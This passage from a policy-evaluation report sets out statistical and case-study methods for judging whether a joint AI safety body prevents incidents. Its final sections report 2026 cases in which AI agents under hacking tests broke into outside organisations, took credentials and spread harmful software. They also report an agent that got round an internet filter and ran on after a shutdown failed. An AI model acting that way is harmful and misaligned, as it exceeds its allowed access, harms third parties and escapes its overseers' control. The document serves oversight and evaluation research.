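All 84 factories were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections and other programmes. Boudreau measured the added effect of one programme, so her results can't show whether the Alliance as a whole made factories safer.

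### What an AI body could randomise

AI companies could introduce several practices in the same way:

| Practice | What the body assigns at random | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents from the internet | Which test environments start first | Unauthorised actions per million agent-hours, from logs |
| Outside audits | Which products the auditors examine first | Failures on a standard test by a different tester, then incidents |
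| Training staff to report near misses | Which teams get the training first | Number of reports, and incidents found in samples of logs |
| Ready-made tests attached to warnings | Which warnings include a test | Share of recipients that fix the flaw within a month |

In the last example, every member still gets every warning at once, because it would be indefensible to withhold a warning about a working jailbreak for weapons questions from half the members as an experiment. Some parts of a body don't allow random assignment at all, because a company has only one board committee and a published standard reaches everyone on the same day.

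Random order doesn't prevent spillovers within a company. OSHA's inspections affected other sites of the same firm, and AI teams that share code and managers are probably more closely connected than two factories in different states. If a practice cuts incidents by 30% in the teams that start first, and the waiting teams cut theirs by 10% by copying it, the comparison again gives 22%. Teams that start first can also influence one another, so the comparison can overestimate the effect too. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that the direction of the error depends on how strongly each group responds.

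Assigning whole products or companies instead of teams would limit copying, but it would leave fewer units to compare. Misuse can also move between products, since someone blocked in a company's chatbot may try its coding tool. Test environments avoid this problem because customers can't enter them. Their logs also record every hour that agents run, so isolating test agents is probably the best practice to start with.

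## How many companies and incidents does a credible estimate need?

A joint safety body could randomise 40 test environments, but an evaluator comparing whole companies may have only six companies, with a few dozen incidents each. A real effect is hard to tell from chance when there are too few incidents, and having too few companies is a separate problem that remains even if each one has thousands of incidents.

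### The margin of error for a ratio of counts

Suppose members have 40 incidents in the year before the body starts and 28 in the year after, with the same exposure. The ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, a fall of 30%. If incidents happen independently of one another, at a steady rate within each year, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the ratio's logarithm is then

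SE = √(1/40 + 1/28) ≈ 0.246.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of log 0.70 ≈ −0.357. Converted back into ratios, it runs from 0.43 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with anything from a 57% fall to a 13% rise.

Dividing the members' ratio by the outsiders' ratio brings in two more counts, and each adds its own noise. With a and b for the members' incidents before and after, and c and d for the outsiders',

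SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

### How many incidents it takes to detect a fall

Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant effect when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires a true effect of about 2.80 standard errors on the logarithmic scale. With a true effect of 1.96 standard errors, the average estimate would just reach the threshold for significance. The other 0.84 raises the share of estimates that pass it to four in five.

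For a 30% fall, the standard error can therefore be at most 0.3567 ÷ 2.802 ≈ 0.1273. If members expect A incidents in the first period and 0.7A in the second,

1/A + 1/(0.7A) = 0.1273², so A ≈ 150.

A before-and-after comparison needs about 150 incidents in the first period and 105 in the second. Adding an equally large group of outsiders, whose rate doesn't change, gives

3/A + 1/(0.7A) = 0.1273², so A ≈ 273.

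That is 273 incidents per group and period at the original rate, or about 1,010 in total. The before-and-after comparison needs fewer only because it assumes no background trend. If the outsiders had ten times the members' exposure and the same incident rate, their counts would add little noise and A would drop to about 162.

The table gives the same calculation for other effects. All the figures assume equal exposure in both periods, and the last column also assumes that incidents occur in groups of three.

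| True fall in members' rate | Before and after only | With equal-sized comparison group | With comparison group, incidents in threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 82 | 245 |
| 30% | 150 | 273 | 820 |
| 20% | 355 | 670 | 2,010 |
| 10% | 1,493 | 2,907 | 8,720 |

Members with 40 incidents a year would take nearly seven years to accumulate 273, and the evaluator would then need nearly seven more years of data after the body started. With one year of data on each side, the evaluator could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 55%, or two thirds if there is a comparison group.

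A small study that finds an effect will probably exaggerate it. If members had 40 incidents in the first year, a before-and-after comparison is statistically significant only if they have 24 or fewer in the second, a fall of at least 40%. If the true fall is 30%, every significant fall the study could find overstates it.

### Variation that more incidents can't remove

Incidents often cluster because one flaw or attacker causes several. If every underlying failure produces three incidents, the variance of the count is three times its mean, so the evaluator needs three times as many incidents (see the table's last column). In effect, the evaluator needs 273 failures per group and period, however many incidents each one causes.

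A company's underlying incident rate can also change between periods, for example because it launches a new product or loses a good security team. Suppose these changes typically move each company's rate 20% above or below its usual level. Data on more incidents at the same companies would make the estimate of each change more precise, but only adding companies would help cancel the changes out, because one company's bad period may coincide with another's good one.

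With n equally large companies in each group, these movements add 4 × 0.2² ÷ n = 0.16/n to the squared standard error. To detect a 30% fall with 80% power, the total squared standard error can be at most 0.0162. With nine members and nine outsiders, these movements alone exceed that limit, so no number of incidents would be enough. Ten of each would need about 21,000 incidents per group and period, and twenty of each about 540. An AI evaluator is unlikely to have twenty comparable companies in either group.

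### Three members and three outsiders

The Standards Authority is due to start with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose an evaluator compares them with three outside developers. The members' incident rates end at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 of their earlier levels, and the outsiders' at 0.85, 0.95 and 1.10. All three members have improved more than any outsider.

In a permutation test, the evaluator relabels the companies in every possible way and counts how often the gap between the two groups is at least as large as the real one. There are

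6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to pick three "members" out of six. Only the true labelling produces so large a gap here, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. No result could give a smaller one. If one outsider had ended at 0.72 instead of 0.85, swapping it with the member at 0.75 would produce a larger gap and the p-value would be 0.10.

This p-value is one-sided because the evaluator looks only for an improvement. An evaluator who would also report harm has to double it, so three members and three outsiders are too few to reach the 5% level. With four of each, there are 70 possible labellings and the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.014. With only one member, the evaluator would need 19 outsiders to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

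The calculation doesn't depend on the number of incidents. Even if each of the six companies had 10,000 incidents, there would still be only 20 ways to choose three companies for the treatment group. Randomising inside companies helps because it provides more units to assign. With 40 test environments, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 for treatment.

If a lottery decides who joins, the test is valid without further assumptions about how incidents arise. If companies choose whether to join, the evaluator has to assume that, without the body, any three of the six would have been equally likely to show the largest improvements. That is doubtful when the three members release the most capable models and experience each wave of incidents first.

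### One state and 35,000 people

Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, study cases where one or a few groups change policy and many don't. For a joint safety body, adding more non-member companies improves the estimate of the background trend, but chance still affects the results of the few members. Data from the non-members can be used to estimate how large that effect tends to be.

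For an AI body with one member, the evaluator would first fit the difference-in-differences regression to all the companies. For each company outside the body, the evaluator would then use the changes that the regression doesn't explain to calculate the effect the company would have seemed to show if it had joined on the member's date. If the member's estimate lies far out in the tails of the distribution of these false effects, chance is a poor explanation for it. Repeating the test for every possible size of effect, and keeping the sizes it doesn't reject, gives a confidence interval.

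Conley and Taber applied their method to Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which from 1993 paid tuition at public colleges in the state for students with good school grades. They had data on 34,902 people in Georgia and 41 comparison areas (40 states and the District of Columbia). The scholarship seemed to raise college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. The usual method, which allows for correlation among people in the same state, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points. Their method gave a much wider interval, −1.0 to 20.7 points, because only one state in this large sample had changed its policy.

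They also ran simulations with 100 groups. A correct test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The last column shows how often their method detected an effect as large as a typical random shock to a group in one period.

| Groups that changed policy | False alarms, usual method | False alarms, Conley and Taber | Real effect detected, Conley and Taber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 4% | 14% |
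| 2 | 36% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 83% |

The method prevents the false alarms, but one or two members provide too little information, so it would usually miss a real effect of that size.

Conley and Taber's method also needs many outsiders, and the smallest simulation had 50 groups in total. With three outsiders, the distribution of false effects would contain only three numbers. The basic version also assumes that members and outsiders are equally prone to random swings. A start-up with four incidents a year can double its count by chance much more easily than a company with 400. A distribution built from start-ups would therefore make the margin of error for Google too wide. If the outsiders run only simple chatbots while the members keep releasing new agents, the margin may be too narrow. Conley and Taber describe an extension that lets the swings vary with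 a group's size, but it still has to estimate that relationship from the outsiders.

If few companies are outside the body but the incident record is long, an evaluator could use earlier periods to estimate how much incidents normally vary. Conley and Taber compare their method to tests for a sudden break at the end of a long series, which take this approach. Three years of earlier monthly data would provide 36 periods. But AI models change so quickly that past months are a poor guide to what is normal now.

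### One break-in or hundreds of incidents?

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator could count that as one incident or as one for each agent, and the choice can determine whether the evaluation finds a reduction in incidents.

Suppose members have 40 events in the first year, 39 involving one agent each and one involving 500. In the second year they again have 40 events, all involving one agent each. The number of events has not changed, but if each agent counts as a separate incident, incidents have fallen from 539 to 40, or by 93%. The Poisson formula gives a range of about 90% to 95% for that fall. This range is too narrow because the 500 agents did not act independently, as they were all in the same test, with the same flaw in its defences.

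There is a simple way to see how much information such a count contains. If the events have sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, the equivalent number of independent incidents is

(m₁ + m₂ + …)² ÷ (m₁² + m₂² + …).

For the first year this is 539² ÷ (39 + 500²) ≈ 1.2, so the 539 incidents provide little more information about the rate than a single incident would.

The best unit to count is usually the event, which includes everything that followed from one failure and would have been prevented by one fix. The evaluator should write this rule down before counting and choose a measure of exposure that matches it. For example, if agents work in teams of hundreds, the number of test runs may measure the opportunities for a break-in better than agent-hours do.

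If a warning stops a break-in after ten agents have joined instead of 500, an event count won't show the benefit, because it records one event either way. The evaluator can report the sizes of events separately, but a few large events will dominate any average, so the average will have a wide margin of error.

### Years without a catastrophe

The most serious incidents may not happen at all during an evaluation. If catastrophes occur independently at a rate of λ per company-year, the chance of seeing none in T company-years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT = log 20 ≈ 3. So after T company-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

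3 ÷ T.

When no catastrophes have been observed, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate at about 3 divided by the number of company-years observed. Six companies that go two years without a catastrophe have accumulated 12 company-years, so the limit is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 catastrophes per company-year, or 1.5 a year across all six companies.

A period without a catastrophe is also likely even if nothing has improved. Suppose the true rate had been one catastrophe per 20 company-years. The chance of none in 12 company-years is then e^(−0.6) ≈ 55% if the body has no effect, and e^(−0.3) ≈ 74% if it halves the rate. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing no catastrophe in that time, put the chance that the body halved the rate at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.55) ≈ 57%. To reject the old rate at the 5% level, the six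 companies would need about ten years (60 company-years) without a catastrophe.

American nuclear power has the same problem. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal year 2025. By the rule of three, a single year with no such events is compatible with an average of up to three a year.

### How the nuclear regulator weighs near misses

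The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies precursors, which are events that could have led to damage to a reactor core if more had gone wrong. It started a programme to analyse them in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

Plant operators have to report safety problems by law. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that an initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. Analysts examine the rest and, where necessary, use a computer model of the plant to weigh the event by how close it came to core damage. There are two main cases:

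- If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given that disruption and whatever equipment had failed.
- If a safety system was broken but nothing called on it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A backup generator that is out of order for three months therefore has a greater weight than the same generator out of order for a day.

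An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, though the threshold for disruptions can be higher at some plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls a precursor "important" if the probability is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. In one, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost grid power, with a probability of core damage of four in a million. The NRC put the probability at six in 1,000 for several faults found in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, including damage to the head of the reactor vessel. A simple count treats the two events as equal, but weighting them by the probability of core damage makes Davis-Besse count 1,500 times as much.

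Adding up the weights and dividing by reactor-years gives, in the simplest version, an estimate of how often core damage should occur. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and an estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 there were 58 precursors but only 0.16 estimated cases per 1,000 reactor-years. The number of precursors per year had nearly doubled, from about 15 to 29, while the estimated risk fell by 93%. (Sattison describes the yearly numbers as about the same, which may be true per reactor.)

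Those were INPO's first two years, but the regulator's orders after the accident could also explain the fall. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its selection criteria and its models. An AI evaluator who changed how near misses are weighted would likewise have to reweigh the old ones.

Weighting brings the measure closer to the harm people care about, but it leaves effectively less data. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them make up about 65% of the total risk. By the formula used for the agents, the 74 are equivalent to at most five equally weighted events. Any trend in the total risk depends mostly on when those two precursors happened.

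Hunter found no significant trend in the total risk or in the rate of all precursors, and no significant rise in any subgroup. The data are too thin to support his reading of this as a sign that the operators' and the regulator's safety efforts remain effective. If 37 precursors had occurred in each half of the decade, the margin of error for the ratio between the halves would run from 0.63 to 1.58, so the underlying rate could have risen by more than half. A test can easily miss a change, as failures of emergency diesel generators show. The 16 such precursors in the latest three years equal the highest three-year total in the programme's history, yet the ten-year trend isn't significant.

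The choice of decade matters too. In its report for 2018, the NRC found a significant fall in precursors from 2009 to 2018. All seven important precursors in that decade had occurred by 2012.

### What links a near miss to a catastrophe

Precursors can stand in for accidents only if accidents grow out of them. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes the link: if additional events occurred, they could complete the accident scenario and the core would lose its cooling. In terms of rates,

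catastrophes = near misses × probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe,

where near misses include those that do go on to become catastrophes. A 30% fall in near misses means a 30% fall in catastrophes only if that probability stays the same, and a joint safety body may well change it.

Suppose AI agents try to leave their test environments 100 times a year and the firewall stops 80 of them, so there are 80 near misses and 20 incidents. The body then gets members to install better firewalls, which stop 95. Near misses rise by 19% while incidents fall by 75%, so an evaluator who used near misses as a proxy for incidents would wrongly conclude that incidents had risen. The evaluator can avoid this error by counting all 100 attempts and measuring separately how often the firewall fails.

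The probability is also easy to underestimate. If an agent has to get past three safeguards and each fails one time in ten, it would get through once in 1,000 attempts if the failures were independent. But an agent clever enough to beat the first safeguard may beat each of the others half the time. It would then get through once in 40 attempts (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Nuclear engineers also have to allow for shared causes, such as a flood that disables two pumps, but an agent, unlike a flood, can look for a way past the next safeguard.

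Some catastrophes may have no near misses that anyone records. If the worst outcome is a criminal using a model to make a pathogen, counting the AI agents that test their firewalls doesn't measure the risk of that happening.

Near misses are therefore most useful when the accident has known steps, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, and when the evaluator finds the near misses by searching logs the same way throughout. Sattison calls nuclear operators' compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute", because the regulator has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. AI developers have no such inspectors, so a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that developers are reporting a larger share of their near misses.

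AI evaluators also lack the NRC's plant models and its decades of data on failed pumps and generators. They could start by grouping events into broad bands, for example by how many working safeguards remained between the event and serious harm, and use standard tests to estimate how often each safeguard fails. The bands would at least separate an agent that was stopped by the first of three barriers from one that got past two, even if nobody could yet say how many events of the first kind should count as much as one of the second.

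## What can the study of single incidents add?

To weight a near miss by how close it came to disaster, an evaluator already has to ask how a single event could have gone differently. The evaluator can also ask whether an incident would have happened, or gone as far, if the joint safety body had not existed. Answering that takes detailed records and someone's judgement of what would have happened otherwise, but it doesn't take hundreds of incidents or twenty companies.

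### Tracing one warning

Political scientists and historians use process tracing to explain single events. The researcher works out what traces each possible explanation should have left, such as messages, dates and people's memories, and looks for them. Some evidence can only rule an explanation out. If a company fixed a flaw on Monday and the body's warning about it arrived on Tuesday, the warning didn't cause the fix. If the warning arrived on Sunday, it could have caused the fix, but many unrelated things also happened before Monday. A note in which an engineer wrote on Monday "fixing this because of the warning" would be much stronger evidence that the warning caused the fix.

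Bayes' theorem shows how far the evidence should move the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that a particular warning prevented an incident. The company's records then show that engineers fixed the flaw the day after the warning came, and that somebody tried to exploit it a week later and failed. The evaluator would expect such records in 60% of cases where a warning prevented an incident. They would also turn up in 10% of the other cases, for example where the company's own staff had found the flaw at the same time. The evidence is six times likelier if the warning worked, so the odds become

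(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 6 ≈ 2.57,

which is a probability of 2.57 ÷ 3.57 ≈ 72%.

If the evaluator searches complete records and finds nothing of the kind, the probability should fall from 30% to 16%, because that outcome has a 40% chance if the warning worked and a 90% chance if it didn't.

The 72% depends heavily on the starting figure of 30%. In the invented example near the beginning, 200 shared items prevented five incidents, a rate of 2.5%. Starting from 2.5%, the same evidence gives only 13%. A prior of 30% makes sense for a warning that already looked unusually important, but not if the evaluator judged it important from the same records used in the update.

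A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first. If the engineer who wrote the note repeats its content in an interview a year later, the interview adds very little. The evidence must also cover the whole claim. The note shows why the company fixed the flaw, but not whether an attacker would have used the flaw.

### Ruling out other explanations

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis around 2001 for public programmes that nobody could test with an experiment. The evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to work, step by step, with the assumptions behind each step, then gathers evidence on whether each step happened. Mayne called the resulting account a contribution story, and the evaluator revises it after collecting more evidence on its weakest points. The claim that the programme contributed is credible if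 the programme did what it planned, the expected steps followed, and other influences don't explain the result just as well.

For a joint safety body, the steps are those from a shared warning to a prevented harm. The evaluator would have to exclude at least these rivals:

- The company's own staff would have found the flaw in time. The dates of their scans and tests help to settle this.
- The company heard about the flaw from somebody else, such as a customer, a government agency or a rival's public report.
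- A new law or a large customer required the change anyway. The evidence would be in compliance files and contracts.
- The attack would have failed, or never come. Engineers can sometimes test this by repeating the attempt on an old, unfixed copy of the system.
- The incident happened after all and nobody noticed.

Contribution analysis can support a statement such as "the warning was one of two reasons for the fix", which is more than most bodies can show, but it doesn't produce a number. The choice of cases matters as much as the analysis, because a body that chooses its own cases will pick its successes. An evaluator should draw warnings at random from the complete list, including those that recipients ignored.

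### How American aviation scored its accidents

Both methods start with a warning that may have worked, whereas a method used in American aviation starts with crashes. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In 1997 airlines, aircraft makers, pilots' unions and government agencies formed a voluntary body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). It adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, a government analyst who took part in CAST's work, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

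The first group of experts studied crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. They took ten well-documented cases, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and marked everything somebody had done wrong or failed to do. They then proposed 106 measures and estimated how effective each would have been. A second group judged whether each measure was feasible, considering technology, money, time, regulation and public acceptance.

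Another group did the same for accidents during approach and landing. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) reports that experts proposed 192 measures and scored 171 of them for effectiveness, from 0 to 6. The implementation team scored feasibility from 1 to 3, multiplied the two scores, and gave priority to any project with a measure that reached 5.1. The scores ranked the measures but were not probabilities, so they couldn't be used to estimate how many accidents the measures would prevent.

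CAST gave that job to a permanent team of analysts. They weighted each past accident by its severity, estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and tracked how far the industry had carried out each project. In outline, the calculation for one project is

fall in risk = sum of (severity × chance of prevention × adoption) ÷ sum of severity.

CAST used this method to estimate that it had removed 73% of the risk by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year. AeroSafety World presents this as a 73% decline in the risk of fatal accidents, but the figure came from experts' scores and records of adoption, not from comparing the number of crashes before and after.

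A second figure, 83%, is the fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits that fall to CAST's own measures and dates it to 2007. *Out Front on Airline Safety*, from the federal aviation regulator (FAA), dates it to 1998 to 2008 and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST's effect depends on how much those other causes contributed. If they would have halved the risk on their own, CAST cut the remaining risk by 66% (0.17 ÷ 0.50 = 0.34). If they would have cut it by 80%, CAST cut the remaining risk by only 15% (0.17 ÷ 0.20 = 0.85).

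*Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, warned that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure worked, and that outside factors could also change the figures. By then, five teams in CAST and its sister programmes had begun to carry out safety measures, but only one had a way to check whether its measures were effective.

### A small version for AI

Suppose a joint safety body wants to know what a new rule for isolating test agents could achieve. A panel studies 20 past incidents and estimates the chance that the rule would have prevented each one. It gives three incidents 0.8, seven 0.3 and ten zero. The expected number of preventable incidents is

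3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3 + 10 × 0 = 4.5,

or 22.5% of the 20. If members apply the rule to 60% of their testing, the estimate falls to 13.5%. This assumes that the 60% is as risky as the rest.

The 13.5% is the effect of the rule. If members would have isolated 40% of their testing anyway, the body raised that share by only 20 percentage points, and its own effect is 22.5% × 0.2 = 4.5%.

Severity weights can greatly change the estimate of how much harm the rule could have prevented. If one of the three incidents scored at 0.8 was 20 times as severe as each of the others, the rule could have prevented about half of the total harm. If the severe incident was instead one of the ten scored at zero, the figure is under 12%. The panel should therefore set its weights before it sees the scores.

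### Hindsight, interests and new kinds of incident

Panels that know how an accident ended tend to overrate measures that would have prevented it. In 1995 an airliner hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. *SE001*, a report on cockpit systems that warn of high ground, describes two studies the government commissioned afterwards. They found that such a system, if installed and working, could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed. That may be nearly right for this equipment, which addresses the exact cause of the crashes. But a panel looking back already knows which alarm mattered, so it may underestimate how hard it is for a crew to pick that alarm out from the others.

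A fairer check uses flights made after the equipment was installed. GAO cites the manufacturer as saying that more than 4,000 aircraft had the system by the end of 1999, and that its alerts had enabled pilots to recover from an impending crash on 14 occasions. Some of those pilots might have seen the ground in time without an alert, and the manufacturer had a financial interest in reporting successes. But the equipment records its alerts, so an independent reviewer could examine all of them. A barrier that logged every attempt by an AI agent to leave its test environment would provide a similar record.

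AI panels could also reduce hindsight bias by reading case files that stop at the warning date. An organiser would mix files on incidents with files on test runs that ended harmlessly, and ask the panel which warnings it would have acted on. If the panel would have acted on nearly all of them, its high score for the warning that preceded a disaster means little, because no company could respond to that many.

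The people doing the scoring may have a stake in the result. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) predicted that 11 new measures would cut the risk of one type of accident by about 70% by 2018 and 80% by 2025. The same team designed the measures and made the prediction. It included Honeywell and Rockwell Collins, which make cockpit equipment, and some of the measures called for new cockpit displays and alerts. It also included aircraft makers and airlines, which had a reason to give expensive measures low scores. The team chose its cut-off score after seeing the ranking, partly to keep a balance between design, training and operations. None of this proves that the scores were wrong, but an AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest when scoring a rule that it wrote or would have to pay for. Two panels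 could score the same cases separately, one with no members from the industry.

Past incidents are also an imperfect guide to future ones. GAO made this point about aviation, where growth and new technology were likely to bring new types of accident, and CAST later began to study incidents as well as crashes. AI changes faster than airliners do, and if half of next year's incidents are of a kind that the isolation rule doesn't affect, the rule's 13.5% falls to just under 7%, even if every score was right.

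### The testing breaches of 2026

Researchers can try these methods on real incidents from 2026, because two developers have published dates. In both cases, models reached outside systems during tests of their hacking ability.

Anthropic's incidents came first, although the company didn't know about them at the time. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In one, a model got credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems, and the model took a security company's credentials. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm, and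 Anthropic attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding about internet access. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI dates the underlying behaviour to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

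Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned this when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

| Developer and event | When the developer knew | Whom it told | Could a shared warning have reached the next developer? |
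|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three break-ins, the first in April | 24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July; the public, 30 July | Not before the Hugging Face attack, unless Anthropic had searched its records earlier |
| OpenAI: signs of trouble from May | Missed some and did not act on others | Anthropic's account mentions no warning before 21 July | Yes, by several weeks, if staff had recognised the signs and passed them on |
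| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, by about 20 July; the public, 21 July | Yes, and the public disclosure did: Anthropic began its review on 23 July |
| Google and Meta: containment failures | No dates in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) | The public, by the end of September | Depends on when the failures happened |

One warning in the table clearly changed what another developer did. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The timing is consistent with this, and a company that calls its review proactive has little reason to credit a rival for it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and found the three break-ins on the second.

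This looks like a contribution to safety, but not by a joint body, because the warning was a public announcement. The warning came too late to prevent the break-ins that Anthropic then found, so it could only have prevented incidents in the tests that Anthropic stopped. The review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If the halt removed 10,000 runs under the same conditions, it prevented about 0.2 incidents on average.

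Sharing this warning confidentially would have gained only about a day, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Sharing the signs from May and June would have given much more time, and a company might tell rivals about such signs in confidence long before it would publish them. But staff can't share a sign they missed, and they are unlikely to alert others to one they didn't think worth acting on themselves.

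Anthropic's side of the table suggests a different remedy, which is to search records sooner. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover its first break-in, but once it looked, it found all three in two days. If it had searched its records at the end of June, a warning could have reached OpenAI more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

CAST's method can compare two possible rules on this evidence. The first requires members to tell one another as soon as they confirm that a model has reached an outside system. It scores zero for the Hugging Face attack, because neither company had yet confirmed such a case. The second requires members to search their test records every month and share what they find. It might score 0.3. A stricter panel could choose 0.1. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's broke through controls, so a warning to check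 for open connections might not have helped.

A later incident at OpenAI gives the lower score some support. On 20 September, two months after the company had learned about the Hugging Face incident in detail, an OpenAI agent got round an internet filter. Fladgate reports that, in what appears to be the same incident, an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. If OpenAI's first-hand knowledge of one escape didn't prevent another, a second-hand warning might not have prevented the first.

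### What public records can't settle

OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page review therefore can't show what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, when a warning would have been most useful, and the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those months.

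An outsider also cannot tell whether any developer passed on a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed in 2025 to share such information. Anthropic's post mentions only the public disclosure. The omission is weak evidence that no private warning came, since a company might well leave a confidential exchange out of a public post.

Anthropic says its earliest incidents happened in April but doesn't date each one. A warning from OpenAI in June might have prevented the later break-ins if they happened in July, but not if they happened in May. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly edited record of a test run and held back the rest to protect the victims. It was also discussing a review in which METR would see all the records, which could settle the dates.

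The best-known incidents may not be typical. Fladgate cites an Axios report that, by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. A joint body might have had no effect on the Hugging Face incident but prevented many smaller ones, or it might have prevented an incident like Hugging Face but few of the smaller ones. A random sample of those cases would show which, but only the companies can draw one.

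Anthropic acted within two days of learning that a rival's models had broken into a well-known company. It might have paid less attention to a confidential note in June about odd behaviour in somebody else's tests. Nobody sent such a note, so even complete records could not show how Anthropic's staff would have responded to one.

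## Who should evaluate the body, how often and with what data?

A joint safety body's members hold most of the records that could show whether it prevented incidents. Auditors will soon see some of them, because each signatory of the White House Accord has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. But an auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, and can do that without learning whether incidents fell. To estimate the body's effect, someone has to collect records for years from several companies, including some outside the body.

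### Audits and evaluations of effect

Suppose members promise to isolate all their test agents from the internet, and one company goes from isolating 10% of them to 70%. An auditor would report a broken promise, yet the change may have prevented most of the company's escapes. A company that had isolated all its agents before joining would pass the audit, although the body changed nothing there.

An evaluator of effect still needs good audits to establish which practices each company really adopted, and when. In Bangladesh, the Alliance credited factories in its records with work they hadn't done, and an evaluator who trusted such records would underestimate the effect of adopting the practice.

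The current AI arrangements are all closer to audits:

| Arrangement | What it does | Start | Could it show that incidents fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's external auditors | Assess whether one company's controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Not without data from other companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Examine risks, incidents and practices inside one company | October 2026 for METR at Anthropic | They might track one company's incidents, but not the rate without the body |
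| Illinois's required audits | Check compliance with the state's AI safety law | 1 January 2028 | No |
| California's criteria for verifiers | Set standards for organisations that assess AI | Due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California's auditor registry | Lists auditors and bars unregistered ones | By 1 January 2029 | No |

Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could combine their findings. Model tests are also a poor substitute for incident counts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

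Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. By 15 October, six people from METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish findings about incidents, so it could perhaps track Anthropic's incident rate over time. To compare companies, it would need similar access at others and permission to combine what it learned.

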